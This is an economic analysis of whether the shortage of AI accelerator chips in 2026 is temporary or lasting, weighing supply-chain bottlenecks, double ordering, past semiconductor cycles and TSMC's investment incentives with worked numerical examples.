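# Is the AI chip shortage temporary or lasting?

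## What is in short supply, and what would make the shortage temporary or lasting

AI accelerators are chips for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, but Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPUs and Trainium. All three companies leave the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the foundry for nearly all advanced accelerators.

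Demand for accelerators has exceeded supply since 2023 and still does in late 2026. On TSMC's October 15 investor call, managers forecast that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report of the call. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large and he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, 郑 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

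Some people expect new factories to end the AI chip shortage within a few years, as in earlier chip shortages, while others expect it to last much longer. They often mean different things by "the shortage", because an AI accelerator needs several inputs that do not all run short at once.

### From wafer to powered building

To make an AI accelerator, Nvidia sends TSMC a design file, and TSMC prints the processor on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary working memory (DRAM) stacked in layers. TSMC joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit, mostly by a packaging method called CoWoS. Manufacturers in Taiwan then assemble the units into server racks. Patel described the chain in about these terms in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive. The racks then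 go to a data centre, where nobody can switch them on until the building has cooling and enough electricity.

An order moves through existing production lines in months. Amazon's Trainium3 gives a rough idea of the pace. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the start of the chip's wafer production to early 2026 and a large rise in output to the second half of the year.

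In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a new fab (a chip factory) takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Spending more money does little to speed up construction, because a manufacturer has to finish the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where production happens, before it can install any tools. Chiam and colleagues identify cleanroom space as the limit on both TSMC and the memory makers.

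Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Patel that new packaging capacity takes two to three years, the same as for chips. Estimates are vaguer further down the supply chain. Huang said only that energy projects take a long time, and named plumbers and electricians as the hardest input to scale up. Rack assembly itself is rarely mentioned as a bottleneck, but cooling is. At a news conference in June, Wei listed cooling systems, testing and power alongside logic chips, memory and packaging as things the AI industry needs, and said that supply "restrictions are everywhere" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

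The shortage also extends to TSMC's suppliers. Wei said at the same news conference that chipmaking equipment was in short supply, and that the equipment makers blamed their component suppliers.

### Why the scarcest input sets total output

An accelerator without memory is useless, and no quantity of spare processors makes up for the missing memory. The inputs go together in fixed proportions. If *W* is the number of wafers available in a year and *w* the number that one accelerator uses, wafers alone would allow *W/w* accelerators. The same goes for memory (*M/m*), packaging (*P/p*), racks (*R/r*) and electricity (*E/e*). The number of working accelerators the industry can add that year is the smallest of these:

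Q = min(W/w, M/m, P/p, R/r, E/e)

The binding constraint is the input that supports the fewest accelerators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are enough wafers for 10 million accelerators, packaging for 9 million and memory for 8 million, with plenty of everything else. Memory then limits output to 8 million, and 20 per cent more wafers would not raise it. Twenty per cent more memory would be enough for 9.6 million, but output would rise only to 9 million because packaging would become the limit.

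Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphone makers will account for 437,000 wafers in 2026 on N3, the TSMC process that the newest accelerators use. If TSMC moved a quarter of those wafers to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, or about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. They add that the extra accelerators would also need memory and packaging. Without those, the move would reduce the supply of phone chips without increasing the supply of accelerators to data centres.

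The amount of each input needed per accelerator also changes. Nvidia's move from Blackwell, its previous generation, to Rubin raises the memory in each accelerator by half. Memory makers would have to supply Nvidia with 50% more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) just for it to ship the same number of units, so memory output can reach a record in a year when memory limits accelerator production more than before.

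How long the shortage lasts depends partly on how companies plan capacity. No company wants to pay for capacity that will sit idle because of a shortage elsewhere in the supply chain. Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC plans its packaging around the limited supply of N3 wafers, since packaging lines would be wasted without wafers to package. This makes sense for TSMC, but it leaves little spare capacity anywhere, so when one constraint eases, another will probably soon limit production.

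The formula is a simplification because it holds for one design at a time, and different designs use different inputs. Blackwell uses TSMC's older N5 family of processes, so a shortage of N3 wafers does not directly cap its output. Designers can also switch packaging methods, such as from CoWoS to Intel's EMIB, and AI companies can get more work out of each chip with better software. These substitutions are modest over a year or so but could be large over five years.

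### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging was the first thing to run short. AI developers rushed to buy accelerators after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when CoWoS was still a niche packaging method with little capacity. Huang told Patel that the industry "swarmed" the problem for two years, doubling capacity several times. But Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* reports that in early 2025 Huang said advanced packaging capacity had grown fourfold in under two years and still called packaging a bottleneck.

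Attention then turned to electricity. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Tom's Hardware that even if the industry made all the GPUs, there would be nowhere to house them "because we don't have the gigawatts". A buyer without enough power would have had to store any GPUs that Nvidia delivered sooner.

By March 2026 Chiam and colleagues had declared a new phase in which silicon was the limit, first N3 wafers and then memory. Wafers became scarce partly because Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main accelerators to N3 at about the same time, onto lines that already served Apple, Qualcomm and other makers of phone and PC chips. The processors and network chips used alongside the accelerators were moving to N3 too. In the SemiAnalysis model, AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Memory supply tightened because HBM uses about three times as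 much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so each line that a manufacturer converts to HBM reduces the total supply of memory.

The order packaging, power, silicon is a fair summary, but the later evidence is messier. In April Huang said that people no longer talked much about CoWoS. Three months later, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. His claim calls for some caution, because he was answering an analyst who had asked whether Intel's rival packaging threatened TSMC, and excess demand was a convenient answer. Still, it fits what he said later in the call about spending. He said the bottleneck is sometimes in making the wafers and sometimes in the steps that follow, and that chip testers had lately run short as well, which is roughly what one would expect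 in a supply chain with so little spare capacity.

Power also remained a concern. In June, DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026) reported that Wei considered electricity and chip capacity the main bottlenecks for AI. By October, TSMC had sent its own staff to inspect construction and power supply at American data centres. Wei described the results as good, according to the Chinese transcript of the call in 张's *台积电法说会*. If he was right, chips were a tighter constraint than power that autumn, at least for the large cloud companies whose sites TSMC inspected.

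### Scarcity, shortage and the queue

This report distinguishes scarcity from shortage. A good is scarce when there is little of it relative to demand and its price is high. There is a shortage when buyers willing to pay the going price cannot get the good. A rare painting is scarce, but there is no shortage if anyone who bids enough can buy it. A shortage occurs only when something keeps the price from rising enough to bring demand in line with supply.

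AI chip prices haven't risen enough to end the shortage, mostly because suppliers choose to hold them down. Huang told Patel that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to the price it has quoted even "if demand goes through the roof". Wei described a similar policy in July. He joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin (TSMC's was 67.7% that quarter), but said that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price rise and that he wanted them to stay in business. Both executives present this as a matter of trust, and it may well be, but it also benefits a supplier that expects to need the same customers when demand is weaker.

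Huang told investors in 2024 that Nvidia tries to "allocate fairly" (Robison, 2024), and the 2026 interview describes how it does this without using price to decide who gets the chips. Nvidia first works out forecasts with its customers, then fills firm purchase orders in the order it receives them. However, if a customer's data centre is not ready, Nvidia may serve another customer first. Access to chips therefore depends partly on electricity, because a company that cannot get power for its building can lose its place to one that can.

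TSMC's allocation is less clear. Wei said in April that the company does not "play favorites among our customers". Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC as a kingmaker that gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics. Both accounts could be accurate if TSMC treats rival AI firms alike while steering wafers toward AI as a whole, which could still leave phone-chip designers waiting for N3 wafers. Customers that commit early also have an advantage. Patel put Nvidia's purchase commitments to foundries, memory makers and packaging firms at almost $100 billion, which a smaller competitor can't easily match.

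Some parts of the market ration supply by price rather than by queue. Makers of ordinary DRAM have let prices climb steeply, so the problem in much of that market is high prices more than a shortage. HBM, which suppliers sell under contract, looks more like a true shortage. Micron has said it can meet only about half to two-thirds of the demand it expects from key customers, according to Tom's Hardware. The rental market has both rising prices and unmet demand. Chiam and colleagues found rental prices rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which are almost two generations old. They also asked all the neoclouds they knew (smaller firms that mainly rent out accelerators) for a small cluster and found everything already taken.

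With prices held down, the price of an accelerator is a poor guide to the size of the gap, so analysts have to rely on what buyers say they want, which is also a poor guide. Wei told investors in July that he believes every customer tells him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, two chip designers may compete for the same data centre and each honestly forecast that it will win, so a foundry that adds up their forecasts counts the same demand twice. Some buyers also double order, requesting more than they need or ordering from several suppliers at once to be sure of getting something.

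A shortage can end without any increase in chip production. If TSMC and Nvidia raised prices far enough, some buyers would drop out and the queue would disappear, but chips would be just as scarce as before. So even if suppliers stopped turning buyers away, that alone wouldn't show that AI chips had become plentiful.

### Temporary, lasting, and three ways it could go

A shortage is temporary if it ends within about one factory-building cycle, roughly three years, because supply catches up or demand falls. It is lasting, or structural as many people call it, if it continues after the factories built in response are producing.

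Counted from 2023, the shortage has lasted about three years. But TSMC's yearly capital spending (what it pays for factories, equipment and buildings) passed its earlier peak only in 2025, as Chiam and colleagues point out, so most of the factories built in response are not yet running. The additional N3 fabs on TSMC's schedule are due to start volume production between early 2027 and 2028. If each takes one to two years to ramp up, the last of them will reach full output in about 2029 or 2030. Queues in 2030 would therefore be strong evidence that the shortage is lasting, but queues in 2028 would not, because some of the new fabs would still be ramping up.

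The shortage could develop in three ways. Supply could catch up, with every input growing until the industry can fill the orders that buyers actually want filled. Demand could fall short because AI companies run out of money or customers, or find that they need fewer chips. Or the shortage could persist and move from one input to another, as it has since 2023.

The last of these is easy to miss when looking at bottlenecks one at a time. Huang told Patel that none of them lasts more than two or three years, and the record on packaging is at least roughly consistent with that. But every bottleneck affects the buyer at the end of the chain, so three two-year bottlenecks, one after another, make a six-year shortage. Huang would presumably reply that Nvidia now looks for bottlenecks years ahead and pays to widen them early, as it has with suppliers of optical networking parts. If that works, each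 new bottleneck should be milder than the one before. TSMC's forecast that supply will be tighter in 2027 suggests it has not worked yet.

A fall in demand would make the forecasts hard to score. Suppose buyers want 15 million accelerators a year and the industry can make 10 million (these numbers are also invented). One forecaster says the shortage will end by 2029 because new factories will raise capacity to 15 million. Then credit becomes scarce, buyers want only 9 million, and the queue disappears within months. The forecaster was right about the date but wrong about the cause, and anyone who had planned on 15 million new accelerators a year would be badly wrong. Chipmakers might also cancel fabs in the slump, and the shortage would then return if demand recovered. Wei allowed for something like this in July, when he said he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but was unsure whether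 it would dip in between.

Even Wei's more hopeful remarks depend on buyers using less. In June, Wei predicted that the supply chain would reach a balance, and the example Wang reports is of PC makers using less memory and downgrading their machines.

If the shortage ends, it may be hard to tell whether supply caught up or demand fell. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that customers hoard chips and double-order when delivery times stretch, which inflates apparent demand until delivery times ease and cancellations begin. A fairly small increase in capacity could therefore clear a much larger backlog, because shorter delivery times would lead buyers to cancel their extra orders. The number of accelerators shipped is probably the best way to tell what happened. If shipments rise to the level buyers had ordered, supply caught up. If shipments stall or fall while the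 backlog disappears, demand fell. If shipments keep rising but level off well below the old orders, and buyers show no sign of financial trouble, much of the backlog consisted of inflated orders.

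## The case that the shortage is temporary

People who call the shortage temporary expect it to end in a glut, as past chip shortages usually have. Jay Goldberg, a technology analyst, made this case in a September 2026 debate with Ben Bajarin on the podcast *The Circuit*, reported in *AI瓶颈大辩论* (鲍, 2026). His main evidence is fifty years of semiconductor cycles. In every upswing, he said, everyone in the industry insists that this time is different, and they always end up with far too much capacity.

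The argument is that high profits persuade every supplier to build at about the same time. Nvidia took in $75.2 billion from data-centre products in one recent quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026), and its gross margin is above 70%. Goldberg counts nearly 20 new TSMC fabs and packaging sites and seven new Micron memory plants, with Samsung, SK Hynix and a subsidised Intel also expanding. Most suppliers held back until Nvidia, Broadcom and the cloud companies signed large long-term orders between late 2025 and early 2026. Because plants take so long to build, most of this capacity will arrive together, in 2028 at the earliest.

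Goldberg expects delivery times to shorten at that point and buyers to cancel their "phantom" orders. A chip factory costs nearly as much to own when idle as when busy, because most of the cost is in the building and machines, so owners cut prices to keep their lines full. Goldberg predicts a price war in 2028 and thinks Nvidia's margins, which he regards as mostly a scarcity premium, will fall toward normal.

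The case that the shortage is temporary doesn't depend on it easing yet. Both sides of the debate start from the same construction schedule, so TSMC's forecast of a tighter 2027 is not evidence against Goldberg. The two sides disagree about 2028, when Bajarin expects demand to exceed supply by 5 to 10%, which would still be a mild shortage.

Dave Vellante, the SiliconANGLE analyst, argues that even if demand for AI is strong and genuine, the bubble will burst if the shortage ends before companies are using their accelerators fully and earning enough from them. Until then, bottlenecks delay finding out whether the industry has overbuilt. Bajarin draws nearly the opposite conclusion, calling the bottlenecks a safety valve because they stop companies from overbuilding as quickly as railway and canal companies once did. The bottlenecks limit how many accelerators companies can install in 2026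 and 2027, but they do much less to limit the number of factories under construction, which is what worries Goldberg.

By late November 2026, investors were worried about a chip glut, according to *AI Stocks' Big Worry* (Peers, 2026). *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk of overcapacity in memory specifically.

### How double ordering works

Suppose three buyers each need 100 accelerators a quarter, and their only supplier can make 150 in total. At first each orders 100. The supplier divides its accelerators in proportion to orders, so each buyer gets 50. Each now expects to receive half of what it orders, so each orders 200.

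The supplier sees orders for 600 units against output of 150, so the gap appears to be 450 when it is really 150. The buyers gain nothing, because all three have doubled their orders and each still gets 50. But a buyer that went back to ordering 100 while the others ordered 200 would get only 30, so none of them wants to be the first to cut its order.

Then a new factory raises output to 360, a fifth more than the buyers need. Each buyer receives 120 and has 20 to spare. The supplier still has 240 units of unfilled orders and believes it is short of capacity, but the buyers cancel those orders. In the next quarter, each buyer orders only 80 because it can use up the spare 20.

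| Quarter | Units needed | Units ordered | Units the supplier can make | Units each buyer gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 150 | 50 |
| 3 | 300 | 600 | 360 | 120 |
| 4 | 300 | 240 | 360 | 80 |

Orders fall by 60% between the third and fourth quarters although nobody's needs have changed, and a third of the supplier's capacity stands idle. If the supplier had believed its order book and built enough capacity for 600, each buyer would have received 200 in the third quarter and ordered nothing in the fourth. (The example assumes that buyers give up on units they failed to get earlier. If they still want them, the drop comes later.)

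In practice, Nvidia's first-come, first-served queue weakens the incentive to inflate any single order, but buyers can still gain by ordering early and joining several suppliers' queues at once. Goldberg says they do this in every shortage. Sellers know this. SemiMedia's *Chip lead times continue to shorten* (2023) reports that in early 2023, as an earlier shortage faded, distributors were reluctant to quote shorter delivery times because they feared that customers would cancel.

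Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, doubts that a well-informed supplier could see through the inflated orders. Chip companies are at the back of the supply chain, several steps away from the end user. Rasgon told Tom's Hardware that semiconductor forecasting is "an unsolved problem" and that most or all managers have "precisely zero" real visibility of demand.

That is probably too strong a claim about TSMC in 2026, because the company has been checking on its customers' customers. But it is a reason to give less weight to any chip executive's forecast for 2028, and equally to doubt confident forecasts of a glut. Rasgon is not making such a forecast. In an interview summarised in Fireside Alpha's *Battle for the AI Data Center*, he said he had heard the word "supercycle" throughout his career and might only now be seeing a real one.

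### Earlier shortages and what ended them

The best-documented case is the shortage of 2020 to 2022, which held up car production around the world. The financial firm Susquehanna tracks the average lead time, which is the time between ordering a chip and receiving it. The average was 13.6 weeks in May 2020, according to fDi Intelligence, and peaked at 27.1 weeks in May 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Fall by a Day as Companies See Some Relief*.

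SemiMedia's *SFG* (2022) reported that by October 2022 many makers of consumer-electronics chips were worried about excess stock, while car and industrial chips were still short. Part of the market had gone from peak tightness to surplus in about five months, yet the average lead time had hardly moved, at 26.3 weeks. Deloitte's *2024 semiconductor industry outlook* put chip inventories in autumn 2023 at more than $60 billion, about the same as a year earlier, so the stockpile already existed when the average buyer was still waiting half a year. Long waits for AI chips in 2026 therefore don't rule out a surplus building up somewhere in the supply chain.

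The glut was worst in 2023. Global chip sales fell 8.2% to $526.8 billion, according to AnandTech's *Global Semiconductor Sales Hit $526.8 Billion in 2023*. Shipments of silicon wafers fell 14.3%, according to the industry association SEMI (2024). Deloitte estimated that factories that had run at around 95% of capacity during the shortage were heading below 70% by the end of the year. Memory makers suffered most. Deloitte calculated that industry sales excluding memory fell only about 3%. Tunguz's *The AI Cost Stack* puts the memory industry's losses at more than $20 billion and its cuts in wafer output at up to 40%.

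That shortage ended more because demand fell than because new factories opened. Christopher Rolland, an analyst at Susquehanna, told fDi Intelligence that lead times fell because of weaker demand and, to a lesser extent, greater supply. People had bought phones and PCs during the pandemic and stopped buying more. In Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022), Rolland also pointed to over-ordering and inventory buildup. A fab approved in 2021 would still have been under construction in mid-2022.

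DRAM has gone through this cycle more often than any other type of chip. In the mid-1990s, several years of high prices led manufacturers to build many new factories. Prices peaked in late 1995 and fell by well over half within about a year as the new output reached the market. The mid-1990s cycle fits Goldberg's account best.

The DRAM shortage that began in 2016 looks more like 2022. Prices rose from mid-2016 to the third quarter of 2018, largely because cloud companies were filling new data centres, and were falling by the end of that year. The shortage turned into a surplus in only a quarter or two, and DRAM sales dropped by more than a third in 2019. Cloud companies had bought well ahead of their needs. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Finds No Broad Peak Signal Across Semiconductor Cycle* (2026) gives the bank's estimate that they held 10 to 12 weeks of chips during the downturn. They could use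 up that stock before ordering more.

These cases support the claim that shortages end, often quickly. They give less support to the claim that new factories end them, because in 2018 and 2022 buyers cut their orders first. Judging by construction schedules, new factories would not end the current shortage until 2028 or later, but a fall in orders could end it in any quarter.

### The squeeze on Nvidia's H100

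AI accelerators have already been through one small cycle. In 2023 most AI developers wanted the H100. According to a Dell manager quoted by TrendForce, Dell's customers in Taiwan waited about 40 weeks for one at the end of that year, and its competitors' customers waited up to 52. From February 2024 Dell's wait was back to 8 to 12 weeks because CoWoS packaging capacity had expanded. Around the same time, TrendForce (2024) reported that customers who had bought large quantities of H100s had started to resell them. Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months* noted that UBS saw the shorter waits as a possible sign that Nvidia's near-term growth was peaking, but still raised its earnings forecasts.

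Rental prices fell further and for longer. According to Cheah's *$2 H100s*, renting one H100 for an hour cost about $4.70 at launch, more than $8 at the height of the 2023 rush, and about $2.85 at the start of 2024. By August 2024, a few chips could be rented for a few days or weeks at $1 to $2 an hour each. The surplus was therefore clear about nine months after the longest waits. Cheah estimated that an H100 cost its owner $50,000 or more to buy and install, and that renting it out for less than $1.65 an hour would lose money over five years.

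More chip-packaging capacity was only part of the reason the shortage eased. Many small companies had raised money in 2023 to train their own models from scratch. By 2024 they could instead adapt free models such as Meta's Llama 3, which usually took four or fewer servers, compared with at least 16 for training from scratch. Some had already paid for clusters they no longer needed, so they sublet them, often by auction. The largest developers were also moving from rented clusters to their own, and chips delayed in 2023 were arriving.

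The cooling of the rental market is good evidence for the temporary view in one respect, because SemiAnalysis predicted it in December 2023, when H100s were still very hard to get (Dylan Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*).

But the surplus was narrow. Cheah's lowest prices were for small clusters, and large ones with fast networking still rented for $2.90 or more. Rents on an ageing chip also tend to fall when a better one is on the way, and Nvidia was saying that Blackwell, the H100's successor, had sold out for the next year. H100 rents later rose again, from $1.70 an hour on one-year contracts in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The industry as a whole stayed short of accelerators even during the year or two when H100 renters got relief.

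### Whether the comparison holds in 2026

In 2021 thousands of car, phone and appliance makers were ordering chips, often through distributors who could not tell what was happening further down the chain. Today a handful of companies buy most of the accelerators. A supplier can ask each of them about its plans and visit its building sites, which should make double ordering easier to catch. But in 2018 a few large cloud companies were also the main buyers, and they still accumulated months of stock. Having so few buyers also makes a reversal more abrupt. If a company that buys a fifth of all accelerators halves its orders, a tenth of demand disappears at once.

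Contracts are also longer and stricter. Suppliers began their current expansion only after customers had signed binding orders, and inflating an order is expensive when the customer has to pay for all of it. In the rental market, SemiAnalysis found AI developers signing for four years or more and agreeing to prepay over 20%, which had been unusual for deals of that length.

People who expect a glut can point out that long contracts didn't protect H100 rents. In 2023, rental companies pushed for contracts of three to five years, typically with 50 to 100% paid upfront, but rents collapsed anyway because customers sublet their chips. A contract determines who takes the loss if the chips turn out to be unnecessary, but it doesn't create demand for them. Binding orders may worsen a glut, since factories keep delivering chips that buyers would otherwise have cancelled. This argument seems right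 about rents and resale prices, but suppliers are better protected than they were in 2022, at least while their customers can pay.

AI chips are also far more specialised than the chips that ran short in the pandemic, which were closer to mass-market goods. Bajarin told Tom's Hardware that AI chips made up less than 0.2% of wafer starts in 2024 but about 20% of semiconductor revenue. Supply of such specialised products takes longer to catch up, but that affects when the shortage ends more than whether it does. Specialisation also leaves owners exposed in a slump, because accelerators have few uses outside AI. The factories are more flexible, since TSMC can make phone chips on N3 and memory makers can switch HBM lines back to ordinary DRAM.

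Low stocks are the biggest problem for the view that the shortage is temporary. JPMorgan estimates that cloud companies hold only two to three weeks of AI chips, about a quarter of the 2018 figure. It also says spending on chipmaking equipment is growing much more slowly than in earlier cycles, and expects no meaningful new capacity before early 2028. According to 李 in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, Rasgon gave a similar timetable in October, with new cleanrooms opening from 2027 and more capacity following in 2028 and 2029. JPMorgan's main worry is long-term contract pricing in memory.

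Low stocks make a sudden glut in 2026 or early 2027 unlikely, but Goldberg is not predicting one that soon. Stock figures also cover only undelivered or uninstalled chips, so they can miss a surplus like the one in 2024, when the surplus H100s were already installed in data centres. Data on how heavily companies use their accelerators would be a better guide.

People have also predicted a glut too early. During the earlier rush for Nvidia chips, an analyst named Richard downgraded the chipmaker AMD in a note preserved in a forum post, *AMD downgraded to "Heck if we know"*. Richard warned that customers were double ordering and predicted that AI chip revenue would reach $125 billion in 2027. By 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business alone was earning more than that every two quarters. Richard may well have been right about the double ordering, but demand grew so fast that it hardly mattered.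 In the example of the three buyers, if each one's needs had doubled to 200 by the time the new factory opened, the inflated orders would have matched what they needed.

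## The case that the shortage is lasting

People who expect a lasting shortage think demand will go on outrunning the factories, as it outran Richard's forecast. Their case rests on four claims:

- Advanced chip capacity takes years to add.
- The few companies able to add it remember past gluts, so they build less than their customers ask for.
- When one input stops being scarce, another becomes the limit.
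- As computing gets cheaper or better, people use more of it in total.

All four claims are at least partly true in late 2026. But some of them support only the conclusion that the shortage will last until the new factories are running, which would still make it temporary.

### Bajarin's gigacycle

Ben Bajarin, Goldberg's opponent in the *Circuit* debate, calls the AI build-out a "gigacycle". In *The Semiconductor Gigacycle* (2025), he argues that it is larger and broader than earlier booms. The PC boom mainly helped makers of microprocessors and ordinary memory, and the smartphone boom helped makers of phone processors and flash storage. AI data centres need processors, memory, networking and storage at the same time, so all of these are in short supply.

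Bajarin's main evidence is revenue. Yearly chip sales were about $650 billion in 2024, and in December 2025 Bajarin expected them to pass $1 trillion by 2030. Seven months later, *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) forecast sales of $1.79 trillion in 2026 and $3.49 trillion in 2030.

Most of that growth comes from higher prices. Bajarin estimates that the number of chips sold will rise only 25 to 30% between 2025 and 2028, while the average price nearly triples. The average is rising partly because sales are shifting toward expensive chips such as accelerators, and partly because chips are scarce. SiliconANGLE notes that memory makes up more than half of an industry forecast of $1.51 trillion for 2026, and attributes the growth to both AI demand and "extraordinary scarcity pricing." Revenue that depends on scarcity is poor evidence that the shortage will last, because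 that revenue would fall as soon as the shortage eased.

The forecasts also change quickly. Bajarin (2026), in *Where AI Constraints Become Pricing Leverage*, forecast revenue growth of 22 to 24% a year from 2025 to 2030, which implies a little over $2.2 trillion in 2030. The $3.49 trillion figure appeared three weeks later. So far the revisions have mostly been upward, which supports the view that analysts keep underestimating AI demand. But a model that changes this much in a month can't establish what the market will look like in 2030.

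Bajarin told Tom's Hardware that supply would stay tight until the industry has built enough computing power "or it's a bubble, and it crashes". He is forecasting a gigacycle that lasts a very long time but eventually ends. Whether the shortage outlasts the current round of factories depends on how suppliers respond to the boom.

### Why slow construction is not enough

Even the factories now being built probably won't end the shortage, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Customers have booked TSMC's capacity on N2, the process after N3, through 2028. They had also booked all the output of a fourth fab in Arizona before TSMC broke ground on it.

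CNAS gives a good reason why construction times matter more now than in 2023. Back then, AI companies could get more wafers and memory without new buildings by outbidding phone and PC makers. But production of AI computing power has been growing more than threefold a year, leaving less and less supply to win from other buyers. AI already accounts for most of the demand for both DRAM and N3 wafers. Once it takes nearly all of them, the supply of AI chips from those lines can grow only about as fast as the lines' capacity. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박's report of the October call, although the company now plans to put most of its new capacity into advanced processes.

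Still, a delay is not a cap. Suppose that factories take three years to build, and that suppliers size them for current demand plus the growth they expect. If they expect growth of *f* a year and demand actually grows by *g*, then the share of demand they can meet when the factories are running is:

((1 + f) / (1 + g))³

With some invented growth rates, this gives:

| Yearly growth suppliers plan for | Yearly growth that occurs | Share of demand they can meet |
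| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 30% |
| 40% | 50% | 81% |
| 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 40% | 30% | 125% |

Every row assumes that factories take three years to build, yet the outcomes range from a severe shortage to a glut. Slow construction magnifies the effect of forecasting errors. If factories took one year, suppliers who planned for 40% annual growth and got 50% would fall short by 7% instead of 19%. But overestimates are magnified too, so slow construction supports Goldberg's argument as much as Bajarin's. The shortage will last only if suppliers repeatedly underestimate demand.

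CNAS firmly forecasts only that supply will stay tight through at least the end of 2026. It says the bottleneck could last for years, but that market forces will eventually raise supply to meet demand. Its policy recommendations, which include restricting chip sales to China, cracking down on smuggling and paying for more computing power for American researchers, would still apply if the shortage lasted only a few more years.

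The CNAS paper cited Wei's statement in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027, but by October TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. One missed date is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if suppliers were still underestimating demand.

### Why a foundry builds less than its customers want

*TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026 in Ben Thompson's technology newsletter Stratechery, gives a reason to think TSMC might keep underestimating demand. TSMC raised its capital spending sharply in 2021, during the pandemic shortage, then let it fall slightly in both 2023 and 2024, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and the cloud companies were already spending heavily on AI. Thompson blames the current shortage on the lower spending in those two years.

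The memory makers also cut back. CNAS notes that they were losing money on memory in 2023 and 2024, and that repeated gluts had already reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones.

Thompson thinks TSMC's caution is rational because TSMC would have to pay for any idle fabs. If it builds too little, it loses some sales, but its customers lose far more because they can't sell AI services without chips. Wei told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that spending $52–56 billion carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC.

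A simple example with invented figures shows how this can lead TSMC to turn down a fab worth building. The figures are the gain or loss, in billions of dollars, from building one extra fab compared with not building it.

| | Demand is strong | Demand is weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC | +10 | −20 |
| Customers | +40 | 0 |
| Both together | +50 | −20 |

If everyone agrees that strong and weak demand are equally likely, TSMC would lose $5 billion on average by building the fab, so it doesn't build, even though TSMC and its customers together would gain $15 billion on average. TSMC would need to be at least 67% sure of strong demand before building, but the fab is worth building for the group if the chance is above 29%. TSMC builds too little because it bears the whole loss if demand is weak and gets only a fifth of the gain if demand is strong, even when nobody is mistaken or too pessimistic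 about AI.

Thompson concludes that asking TSMC to build more is useless, and that only competition would persuade it. Suppose Samsung or Intel could take business worth $15 billion from TSMC if demand is strong and TSMC hasn't built the fab. Not building would then cost TSMC $7.5 billion on average, more than the $5 billion it expects to lose by building, so it would build. The rival's own factories would add still more supply.

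Thompson also explains why this competition has been slow to appear. Getting a chip to work on another foundry's process takes years, and a customer that switches risks a worse product and a late launch to save a small part of the system's cost. Each customer would like TSMC to have a strong rival, but would prefer that someone else take the risk of being its first big client.

Besides more competition, another remedy is for customers to promise to pay TSMC $12 billion if demand turns out to be weak. TSMC's possible loss would shrink to $8 billion, and at even odds it would expect to gain $1 billion by building. Its customers would still expect to gain $14 billion. Prepayments work in roughly this way, as do contracts that oblige a customer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it.

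Such deals are becoming more common. Bajarin describes shortages pushing buyers into long-term agreements, prepayments and reservation fees, and treats these as signs that a supplier's high prices will last. But if the money pays for new factories, they could equally be signs that the shortage will end. A fee that only reserves space on an existing production line changes who gets chips without adding any.

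A contract can move only so much risk. The promised $12 billion falls due when demand for AI is weak, which is when AI companies are least able to pay. A promise from Microsoft protects TSMC much better than one from a neocloud that bought its accelerators with debt.

TSMC has become less cautious since Thompson wrote. Its January budget was about a third more than the $41 billion it spent in 2025, and in July it raised the range to $60–64 billion, about 50% more than in 2025. Its finance chief said that spending over the next three years would be "even more significantly higher" than over the past three. Analysts' forecasts for its 2027 spending average $75 billion, according to 张, and UBS expects $90 billion. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, but it is now building more N3 fabs because of AI demand.

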